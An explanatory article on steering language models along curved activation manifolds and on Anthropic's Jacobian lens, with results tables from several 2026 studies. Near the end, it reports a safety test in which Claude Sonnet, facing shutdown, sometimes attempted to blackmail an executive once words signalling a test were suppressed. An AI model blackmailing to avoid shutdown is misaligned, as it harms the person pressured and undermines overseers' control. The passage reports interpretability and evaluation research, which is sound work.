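Suppose the seven days lie on a circle of radius 1, with Monday at (1, 0), Tuesday at (0.62, 0.78) and so on round to Friday at (−0.90, −0.43). A steering vector from Monday to Friday moves the activation along the straight line between them, which never comes close to Tuesday, Wednesday or Thursday. Halfway along, the activation is at (0.05, −0.22), only 0.22 from the centre. The nearest days are Saturday and Sunday, each 0.81 away, while Wednesday, the middle of the working week, is 1.22 away.

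If distance from the centre stands for the feature's strength, as in Olah's definition, the halfway point weakly represents a weekend day. Moving round the circle keeps the feature at full strength, but each step needs a different vector, such as (−0.38, 0.78) from Monday to Tuesday and (0, −0.87) from Thursday to Friday.

### One curve for activations, one for outputs

Wurgaft, Rager and colleagues (2026), in *Manifold Steering Reveals the Shared Geometry of Neural Network Representation and Behavior*, tested whether following the curve gives more natural outputs. They used Llama 3.1 8B and four kinds of question, about weekdays, months, letters of the alphabet and ages. For weekdays, the procedure was:

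1. Ask all 49 questions of the form "What day is four days after Monday?" and record the activation vector in layer 28 of 32, just before the answer. Reduce the vectors to their 64 main dimensions, average those with the same correct answer, and fit a smooth curve through the seven averages.
2. Do the same with the outputs. Each output is a list of eight probabilities, one for each day and one for all other tokens. These also form a loop, because a model that answers "Friday" gives most of the remaining probability to Thursday and Saturday.
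3. Choose two days and mark 50 points between them on the activation curve. Put each point in place of the model's own activation on 16 questions and record the outputs.
4. Measure how far these outputs are from the output curve.

For the last step, they compared an output *p* with the nearest point *q* on the output curve. The sum of √(*pᵢqᵢ*) over all answers is 1 if the two are identical and 0 if no answer has a nonzero probability in both. The score adds up −log of this sum over the 50 points, so a lower score means more natural outputs. They also checked how well distances along the activation curve and straight-line distances between activations match distances on the output curve.

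| Task | Match with output distances: along the curve | Match with output distances: straight line | Score: along the curve | Score: straight line |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Weekdays | 0.99 | 0.89 | 0.34 | 0.93 |
| Months | 0.89 | 0.53 | 0.36 | 1.09 |
| Letters | 0.999 | 0.71 | 2.42 | 6.95 |
| Ages | 0.999 | 0.36 | 5.21 | 13.49 |

On average, the straight line scored 2.8 times as high as the curve. Goodfire's *Steering Along Manifolds to Control Neural Networks*, a summary of the study, describes the path from Monday to Friday. Along the curve, the probability passes from Monday to Tuesday, Wednesday, Thursday and Friday in turn. Along the straight line, some of the predicted tokens aren't days at all, which fits the faint signal near the centre. (The shorter way round the circle goes through the weekend, so even a steering method that follows the curve has to choose a way round.)

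The difference for weekdays is smaller than the ratio of 2.8 suggests. On the straight line, a total of 0.93 over 50 points means a typical overlap of 98% with a natural output, compared with 99% along the curve. Most points on the straight line therefore produce ordinary answers, and the damage probably comes from a short stretch in the middle where the answer jumps. The difference is larger for ages, where the typical overlap is 76% on the straight line and 90% on the curve, and even the curve produces outputs noticeably different from natural ones.

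The straight line and the curve also end at the same day, so someone who only wants the model to say "Friday" can use the straight line and ignore the points in between. The curve matters when someone wants an intermediate value or can't tell in advance how far a given steering strength will move the activations.

### Starting from the outputs

Wurgaft and colleagues then reversed the experiment. They picked 20 points on the output curve and searched for a path of activations that would produce those outputs. The search started from the straight line and didn't use the activation curve. If the model uses the activation curve, the search should bend the path towards it.

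The paths found by the search partly followed the activation curve. On a scale where 1 means an exact match, they scored 0.77 for weekdays, 0.75 for months, 0.78 for letters and 0.47 for ages, while straight lines scored between 0.23 and 0.42. For every task but weekdays, the researchers added a small penalty to keep the search away from unusually long activation vectors. Those vectors offered a shortcut, so the activation curve isn't the only route to these outputs.

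The match between the two curves is less surprising because the steering happens at layer 28, when only a few layers remain and the model has already computed the answer. Feucht and colleagues could read a circle for the answer reliably from about layer 22. Steering at layer 28 changes which answer the model gives, but doesn't show that the model uses the curve to calculate it. Wurgaft and colleagues list steering the intermediate steps of a calculation as future work.

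Two further tests went beyond single curves in familiar material. In the first, the researchers assigned ordinary words such as "film" and "rain" to the squares of a 5×5 grid and gave Llama a 2,048-word random walk over the grid. Llama's activations for the 25 squares formed a curved sheet. Steering along one dimension of the sheet changed the predicted row but not the column, while steering in a straight line made the prediction jump between distant squares. The grid existed only in the prompt, so statistics about these words in the training data can't explain the sheet's layout.

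The second test used a small network trained to predict video frames of a car in a valley. Steering along the curve moved the car smoothly uphill, while steering along a straight line made it blur and then jump to its destination. Straight-line distances between activations barely correlated with distances along the output curve (*r* = 0.06), because the activation curve folds back on itself. Distances along the activation curve correlated much better (*r* = 0.99), but this is weak evidence. The researchers calculated the output probabilities from the distances between an activation and points on the activation curve, so the two curves were bound to resemble each other. The video frames are better evidence because the network generated them itself.

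### An outside rerun

The comparison in Llama changed both the path and how much of the activation was replaced. Wurgaft and colleagues replaced the whole activation vector of 4,096 numbers when steering in a straight line, but only its 64 main dimensions when steering along the curve, keeping the rest of what the prompt had produced. Part of the benefit of steering along the curve could come from keeping the rest.

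In *Riemannian-Manifold Steering*, Oozeer, Raval and colleagues (2026) reran the four tasks with both methods confined to the 64 dimensions. They also tried their own method, which doesn't require the correct answers or their order. It trains a small network to give activations new coordinates, in which activations that lead to different outputs are far apart. The steering path is the shortest route between two activations, measured in those coordinates. The table shows how unnatural the outputs were (lower is better) and the target answer's probability at the end of the path.

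| Task | Unnaturalness: straight | Unnaturalness: fitted curve | Unnaturalness: learned path | Target probability: straight or fitted curve | Target probability: learned path |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Weekdays | 0.101 | 0.101 | 0.009 | 0.05 | 0.20 |
| Months | 0.112 | 0.115 | 0.046 | 0.13 | 0.47 |
| Letters | 0.026 | 0.023 | 0.035 | 0.06 | 0.07 |
| Ages | 0.188 | 0.208 | 0.531 | 0.14 | 0.79 |

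With this change, the fitted curve lost its advantage over the straight line, but neither method worked properly in the rerun. In the weekday task, the most likely token was a day at only 4% to 5% of the points, whereas Wurgaft and colleagues had obtained orderly transitions from the same 64 dimensions. The rerun used the chat version of the model and many paraphrases of each question, which may explain the failure. The failure casts doubt on how robust the original result is, but we can't determine from it whether the curve or the preserved dimensions produced that result.

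The learned path has the same problem in reverse, since it replaces all 4,096 numbers. Its two ends are fixed, so a straight line between the same full vectors would finish at the same activation and give the target the same probability. The high target probabilities are therefore not evidence for a curved path. Oozeer and colleagues suggest testing a straight line through all 4,096 dimensions as a follow-up. Their 22 networks restricted to 64 dimensions steered no better than the straight line. On ages, the learned path passed through only 14% of the values in between, compared with 95% for the fitted curve.

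### Changing a mean without changing the spread

Steering along a straight line can also unintentionally change a second quantity. In *The Shape of Beliefs*, Sarfati, Bigelow and colleagues (2026) gave Llama 3.2 1B long lists of whole numbers, such as 533, 460, 689, drawn from a normal distribution. After about 100 numbers, the model's probabilities for the next number closely matched the distribution. Every number from 0 to 999 is a single token for this model, so they could read its estimates of the mean and the spread (standard deviation) directly from these probabilities.

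They kept the spread at 100 and varied the mean from 300 to 700. The average activations formed a curve. They then took a list with mean 300 and, in the last layer, added half the difference between the average activations for means 700 and 300. The output's mean rose towards 500 as intended, but its spread grew well beyond 100. When they moved the activations along the curve instead, the spread stayed close to 100. An independent reproduction on the same model got the same result.

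The inflated spread isn't an obvious consequence of a straight step in the last layer. Apart from a rescaling of the vector's length, the model computes its scores for the next token linearly from that layer, so a halfway vector gives the average of the two sets of scores. For perfect normal distributions with spread 100, the scores are −(*x* − 300)²/20,000 and −(*x* − 700)²/20,000, up to constants. Their average is

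−(*x* − 500)²/20,000 − 2,

which is a normal distribution with mean 500 and the same spread. The model's scores must therefore depart from this formula, probably for numbers far from the mean, which are rare in the prompt. A straight line would have been the right path for a model that represented normal distributions exactly.

The output's spread also widens when the model changes its own estimate. When Sarfati and colleagues switched the source from mean 300 to mean 700 after 1,000 numbers, the output's mean adjusted quickly, but its spread first widened and took about 300 tokens to return to normal. A wider spread is sensible when the evidence has just changed. Under straight steering it is a fault only because the aim was to change the mean alone.

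Probes for the mean had similar limits. A probe trained to distinguish lists with mean 300 from lists with mean 350 was less accurate on pairs further along the curve. Steering along the difference between the probe directions for 700 and 300 also increased the spread. Blending the directions of neighbouring probes along the way kept the spread steady, but only between about 300 and 500.

Olah's definition of linearity requires features to add. Sarfati and colleagues tried to rebuild the activations for every combination of mean and spread by adding a curve for the mean to a curve for the spread, and failed, so these two quantities don't add. A defender of the definition could treat them as a single two-dimensional feature, which would only have to add to other features, but the experiment doesn't test whether it does.

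### Traits with no known curve

Nobody knows in advance how to order the values of concepts such as power-seeking or rudeness, or whether those values lie on a curve. In *Curveball Steering*, Raval, Song and colleagues (2026) therefore use a general method for finding curved structure. (Three of them also took part in the rerun by Oozeer and colleagues.) The method extends each activation vector with products of its numbers, so that (*a*, *b*) becomes, up to constant factors, (*a*, *b*, *a*², *ab*, *b*²). It finds the main dimensions of these longer vectors, adds the difference of means in those dimensions, and converts the result back into an ordinary activation vector. The conversion is approximate, so the method also adds back the part of the original vector that the main dimensions can't represent.

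A straight step in the longer vectors corresponds to a curved step in the original ones, and the size of the curved step depends on the starting point. For example, adding 1 to *a*² moves *a* from 1 to 1.41, but if *a* starts at 3, it moves only to 3.16.

The researchers compared this with an ordinary difference of means in two small chat models, Llama 3.2 1B and Microsoft's Phi-3.5-mini. For four behaviours, they measured the largest rise in the probability of the multiple-choice answer that matched the behaviour. For four traits in free text, a language model scored the rise on a 100-point scale.

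| Behaviour or trait | Phi, straight | Phi, curved | Llama, straight | Llama, curved |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Accepting correction | 2.1 | 93.4 | 21 | 17 |
| Power-seeking | 2.9 | 14.9 | 16 | 47 |
| Self-awareness | 0.6 | 25.4 | 14 | 24 |
| Wealth-seeking | 2.3 | 6.7 | 15 | 28 |
| Excitement | 90 | 90 | 41.4 | 37.9 |
| Humour | 85 | 75 | 54.9 | 28.2 |
| Rudeness | 61 | 100 | 85.7 | 26.1 |
| Sadness | 85 | 100 | 15.4 | 19.5 |

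On multiple-choice questions, the curved method beat linear steering in seven of eight comparisons and did 23 percentage points better on average across all eight. Without the extreme result for accepting correction in Phi, the average is 13 points. In free text, it won three comparisons, tied one and lost four, and did 5 points worse on average. Raval and colleagues write in their abstract that the method "consistently outperforms" linear steering, which is true of most of the multiple-choice comparisons but not of the free-text ones.

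The straight vectors barely changed Phi's multiple-choice answers, although they changed its free text by 61 to 90 points. The strength or the layer may have been a poor choice for those questions, in which case the gains in Phi are weak evidence for steering along curves. The scores also measure only how strongly a trait appears, so they can't show whether staying on the curve does less damage to the rest of the output, which is its main expected benefit.

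A handful of straight vectors, each used on its own kind of prompt, might produce much of any real gain from steering along a curve. Raval and colleagues found some evidence for this in Llama when they divided the activations for accepting correction into clusters and computed a separate steering vector for each. These vectors differed clearly from the overall one and formed groups of their own. This possibility would also fit Braun's suggestion that hard-to-steer behaviours need more than one direction.

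### How far a straight step can go

On a circle of radius *r*, a straight step between two points separated by an angle *θ* strays from the circle by at most *r*(1 − cos(*θ*/2)). If the seven days of the week are evenly spaced on a circle of radius 1, this maximum error is 0.10 for a step of one day, 0.38 for two and 0.78 for three. Halving a short step cuts the error to about a quarter, so a straight vector approximates small changes well even where the feature is curved.

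Raval and colleagues found the same pattern in artificial data, where they placed two groups of points on a sphere and varied its radius. The two methods performed similarly when the radius was above 5. Below about 1.25, straight steering pushed the points far off the sphere, and higher strengths pushed them farther.

Following a curve also takes more preparation. Braun found that 150 pairs of examples are usually enough for a stable steering vector, while Raval and colleagues generated 8,000 to 10,000 conversations for each behaviour. Wurgaft and colleagues needed the correct answer to every question to compute their averages, and for letters and ages they also supplied the order. Their method also requires the concept's values to be possible next tokens, because it uses a single set of probabilities to find the output curve. Refusal and sycophancy show up over whole answers, and Wurgaft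 and colleagues say it remains to be tested whether such concepts have a geometry that outputs would reveal.

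## The Jacobian lens: a linear readout of what Claude could say

To find curves in Llama's activations, Wurgaft and colleagues needed concepts whose values are possible next tokens, such as the days of the week. A newer method from Anthropic, the *Jacobian lens*, also works backwards from a model's outputs, but it finds a straight direction for every token in the vocabulary. Gurnee, Sofroniew and colleagues (2026) introduced it in *Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models*. A token's direction is the one that, averaged over many texts, makes the model more likely to produce that token now or later. The researchers mostly studied Claude Sonnet 4.5 and repeated key tests on the smaller Haiku 4.5 and the larger Opus 4.5.

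### One matrix in place of the later layers

A small change to one number in an activation vector passes through the remaining layers and alters the final vector at the same token and, through attention, at later tokens. The effect is proportional to the size of the change, so a table of slopes, called the *Jacobian*, describes it. Each entry gives the change in one number of the final vector per unit of change in one number of the original vector.

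Building and using the lens takes three steps:

1. For a given layer, compute the Jacobians from each token to itself and to all later tokens, in 1,000 texts of 128 tokens each.
2. Average them. This gives a single square matrix *J* for the layer.
3. To read an activation vector *h*, multiply it by *J* and apply the model's usual output step, which gives every token a score.

In symbols,

lens(*h*) = softmax(*W* · norm(*J h*)),

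where norm rescales the vector and *W* contains the output vector of every token. One fixed matrix thus stands in for all the later layers.

The averaging removes effects that depend on the context. Suppose in one text, raising the first number of *h* by 1 raises the score for "spider" by 1, and raising the second by 1 raises the score by 2. In another text, the effects are 1 and −2. The averages are 1 and 0, so the direction for "spider" keeps only the first number, which has the same effect in both texts. Hernandez and colleagues had also averaged slopes, but over eight examples of a single relation, such as country to capital.

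This average exists for any network trained by gradient descent, so evidence that the model stores concepts as directions has to come from the readings and from edits, not from the matrix itself.

### Other lenses

The logit lens, which Billa used to predict where steering would work, skips the matrix and applies the output step directly to *h*. It assumes that a direction means the same thing in every layer, which is a reasonable approximation near the end of the model but a poor one earlier. The *tuned lens* corrects for this with a linear map for each layer, trained to match the model's final prediction.

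The three lenses differ most on prompts that need an unspoken intermediate step. In one example, the model had to identify Mars to answer "red". The Jacobian lens showed "color", then "Mars", then "red" in successive layers. The logit lens also showed "Mars" and "red", but only meaningless fragments in the first 58% of the model's layers. The tuned lens showed "red" from 38% of the way through the model onwards and mostly missed the earlier steps.

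Anthropic published invited responses to the study from outside experts as *External commentary on Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models* (Dehaene, Naccache and colleagues, 2026). One of the experts, Neel Nanda, who leads language-model interpretability at Google DeepMind, explains that a trained map learns what the final layer usually contains when "basketball" is present at the current layer, including whatever the later layers will infer from it. A Jacobian instead measures the effect of adding a tiny amount of "basketball", too little to trigger those inferences.

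Gurnee, Sofroniew and colleagues compared three lenses on six sets of prompts with known intermediate steps, and the Jacobian lens found the steps most reliably on all six. But it was the worst of the three at predicting the next token at most layers, as one might expect, since it isn't trained to do that. Nanda points out that versions of the Jacobian lens restricted to the current token scored only slightly better than the logit lens, so most of the measured advantage comes from including later tokens.

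The blog article *J-Space* (2026) shows the same difference in Gemma 3 4B, an open model with 34 layers. For the prompt "FACT: the animal that spins webs has", the Jacobian lens ranked "spiders" first in layers 22 to 24. The logit lens showed "spider" only after layer 26. This is a single prompt, and *J-Space* did not test whether editing the direction changed Gemma's output.

### The J-space and the swap

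As in superposition, there are more lens directions than dimensions, so many combinations of them add up to the same vector. Gurnee, Sofroniew and colleagues therefore allow only sums of a few directions, usually at most 25, with no negative coefficients. The *J-space* is the set of all such sums. It isn't a linear subspace, because adding two of its points may require 50 directions. An activation vector's J-space component is the nearest point in the J-space.

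The lens's set of directions resembles the dictionary of a sparse autoencoder, except that each direction corresponds to a token. To choose how many directions to use, the researchers added them until the next one improved the reconstruction no more than a random direction would. In the middle layers, the limit was typically about 25 directions. Those directions never explained more than 10% of the variance in activations beyond what the same number of random directions explained.

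To edit a concept, the researchers swap the amounts of two words. Suppose the direction for "spider" is (1, 0, 0) and the one for "ant" is (0.6, 0.8, 0):

| | Amount of "spider" | Amount of "ant" | Activation vector |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before | 2 | 0.5 | (2.3, 0.4, 5) |
| After | 0.5 | 2 | (1.7, 1.6, 5) |

The third number stays at 5 because neither direction includes it. The two amounts have to be worked out together, since the dot product of the original vector with the "ant" direction is 1.7, mostly because of interference from "spider".

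If the amounts are *a* and *b* and the directions are **v** and **w**, the swap adds (*a* − *b*)(**w** − **v**), here 1.5 × (−0.4, 0.8, 0). The swap is a steering vector whose strength depends on how much of each concept is already present, so it does nothing if neither is present.

These directions are meant for reading, so adding one may also change other features, as adding the French probe's weights did. Nanda expects errors in the directions to matter more for editing than for reading, because removing an inaccurate direction removes only part of the concept, and compensating with a stronger edit also amplifies the error.

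A test of reuse gave mixed results. The researchers swapped "France" for "China" in prompts about a country's capital, language and continent, and Claude answered "Beijing", "Chinese" and "Asia". Across 16 kinds of question about countries, months, animals and numbers, the correct new answer ranked first in 76 of 192 trials, and in 101 when they doubled the strength of the swap. Most failures occurred where the original concept was barely present along its direction, as the formula predicts.

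Swaps worked best for countries and worst for number words. Gurnee, Sofroniew and colleagues suggest that Claude either calculates with small numbers outside the J-space or represents them in a form that doesn't match the directions for number tokens. The helices found in other models would fit the second explanation, but this experiment doesn't test it.

### A small part with a large effect

The next experiments compared the J-space component of a concept with the rest of the model's representation of it. The researchers recorded activations after prompts of the form "Tell me about [concept]" and subtracted the average for 100 other concepts. The J-space component, here a sum of 16 word directions, accounted for a median of only 6–7% of the resulting vector's variance.

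The researchers then asked Claude to think of something in a category, such as a sport, and name it. When Claude was about to answer "Soccer", a swap with "Rugby" made it answer "Rugby". They repeated the swap with each part of the concept vectors and counted how often the new word entered the five most likely outputs.

A second experiment used questions with an unspoken intermediate step. For "The number of legs on the animal that spins webs is", replacing "spider" with "ant" changed the answer from 8 to 6. The researchers built the concept vectors for this experiment from other prompts that implied the same intermediate concept. The J-space component explained about 10–15% of these vectors' variance. The table shows both experiments.

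| What the researchers swapped | Naming: new word in top five | Two-step questions: new answer first |
|---|---|---|
| Word directions alone | 88% | 60% |
| J-space component | 59% | 61% |
| The rest of the concept vector | 5% | 28% |
| The rest, with the J-space amounts held fixed | 0% | 6% |

The naming result partly follows from the method, since the lens selects directions that make the model say a word. The researchers also scaled all the edits to the same length. A component with 6–7% of the variance has about a quarter of the full vector's length, so scaling enlarged it about four times as much as the rest. The experiment therefore shows that a step of a given length has far more effect inside the J-space than outside it, but not how much each part contributes at its normal size.

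The two-step questions are better evidence because Claude never outputs the intermediate word. On these questions, swapping the rest of the vector changed the answer in 28% of trials, mostly because later layers used it to write the new concept into the J-space. When the researchers held the J-space amounts fixed, which blocked this route, the effect nearly disappeared.

In a set of 50 two-step questions, swapping word directions gave the new answer in 70% of trials for Sonnet and Opus and 54% for Haiku. But the "spider" direction might already contain some "8", in which case swapping it would edit the answer directly. For successful trials in Sonnet, the researchers also swapped the answers themselves, at different depths. Swapping the intermediate concept took effect about 17% earlier than swapping the answer, which suggests that the model uses "spider" before it has computed "8". Nanda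 finds this persuasive, although the two swaps were about equally effective in some of the prompts he examined in Qwen 3.6 27B, an open model.

Longer calculations leave a similar trace. For (4 + 17) × 2 + 7, the lens on Opus 4.5 ranked 21 first, then 42 about eight percentage points deeper in the model, and 49 only in the final layers. The lens can also show plans. After "The soldier marched into the night", Sonnet planned to rhyme with "fight" and wrote "Prepared to face the coming fight". Swapping the planned "fight" for "light" changed the ending to "morning light", so the edit also changed the word before the rhyme.

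### Switching the J-space off

Gurnee, Sofroniew and colleagues tested what the model can do without the J-space by removing the activations' components along the ten most active word directions at every token, across a range of layers. They spared the directions for any words among the ten most likely next tokens, so that the edit would interfere with intermediate steps more than with saying the answer. They tried three ranges of layers, called light, medium and heavy.

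Under the heavy version, accuracy on the two-step questions fell from nearly perfect to nearly zero. Performance barely changed on multiple-choice knowledge questions, sentiment classification and finding answers in a passage. The model was worse than the intact Haiku 4.5 at summarising, translating and writing sonnets. Its performance on school mathematics problems fell much less when it wrote out its working, probably because it could then read the intermediate results from the text.

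A narrower experiment separates readable features from used ones. The researchers gave Claude passages in Spanish and swapped "Spanish" for "French" while it read the question:

| Task | Before the swap | After the swap |
|---|---|---|
| Name the language | Spanish | French |
| Name an author who wrote in it | García Márquez | Victor Hugo |
| Continue the passage | Fluent Spanish | Fluent Spanish |
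| Does the language change partway through? | Yes | Yes |

The results were similar across eight passages. The lens showed the language's name about equally often in all four tasks, but the swap changed the answers only in the first two. A model can therefore use a direction in some tasks but not others, even when the direction is equally readable in all of them.

Counts of characters in a line, which lie on a curve in Claude 3.5 Haiku, behaved differently. When Sonnet only had to break lines, no counts appeared in the lens, and swapping counts had no effect. When the researchers asked for the length of a line, counts appeared, and swapping them changed the answer from 46 to 65. So Claude can put the count into words when asked, but its line breaks depend on some other representation of the count.

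Suppressing selected words can also change how a model behaves in a safety test. In one scenario, Claude Sonnet works as an email assistant and finds material it could use to blackmail an executive who plans to shut it down. The lens showed "fake" and "fictional" early in the prompt. When the researchers removed 28 directions for such words, Sonnet described the situation as a test in 3% of runs, down from 71%, and attempted blackmail in 13 of 180 runs, up from none. It still refused in the other 167, so its good behaviour didn't depend only on recognising the test.

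### What lies outside

These results support the weak form of the linear representation hypothesis. For some concepts, one fixed direction works for both reading and editing in many contexts. This is stronger evidence than a steering vector that works on familiar prompts, because the lens averages over unrelated texts and the researchers used the same swap for several questions. But the readout and edit apply to only a small part of the activations.

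A feature outside the J-space can still be linear. Most sparse autoencoder features in Claude have directions that don't align with the J-space, and many of these respond to grammar or other low-level properties of the text. The remainder could contain many more linear features without a word of their own, as well as curves, but we can't measure their proportions with the lens. Share of variance also doesn't measure share of information, since a feature with small activations can greatly affect the output.

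Some of the omissions occur because the lens can only show single tokens. "Blackmail" appears only as "black", and "photosynthesis" as "phot". Gurnee, Sofroniew and colleagues therefore built a *template lens*, which averages activations from passages that stop just before a chosen word. It found words of up to four tokens about as reliably as single-token words, and swapping "Tchaikovsky" for "Beethoven" changed the model's answer about a composer's nationality from Russian to German. However, like the tuned lens, it sometimes skips the intermediate steps and shows the answer.

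Readings from roughly the first third of the layers are mostly noise, and the researchers don't know whether those layers lack such concepts or store them in a form the lens can't read. They also can't interpret some readings from later layers. Even a clear reading is only a list of words, so "spider", "legs" and "eight" may all appear without any sign of how the model relates them. The researchers consider the lens an approximation and advise against relying on it alone to monitor a model, because well-practised behaviour may bypass the J-space.

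Anthropic's *A global workspace in language models* (2026) compares the J-space to the shared workspace in one theory of human consciousness, though some of the invited commentators question how close the match is. The paper leaves open whether Claude feels anything.

Anthropic also released code for the method, and the interpretability site Neuronpedia offers ready-made lenses for dozens of open models. Nanda reports replicating the core claims on Qwen 3.6 27B. He is convinced that models keep intermediate results in a form many of their circuits can use, but he is less sure about the detailed properties Anthropic attributes to the J-space. Some of these may not carry over to other models. He expects the lens to miss some concepts. For example, he says, a model that splits numbers into single digits probably has a direction for twenty-two, but no token for the lens to attach to it. He also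 expects many false positives, and would use the lens mainly to suggest hypotheses when investigating a model's behaviour.
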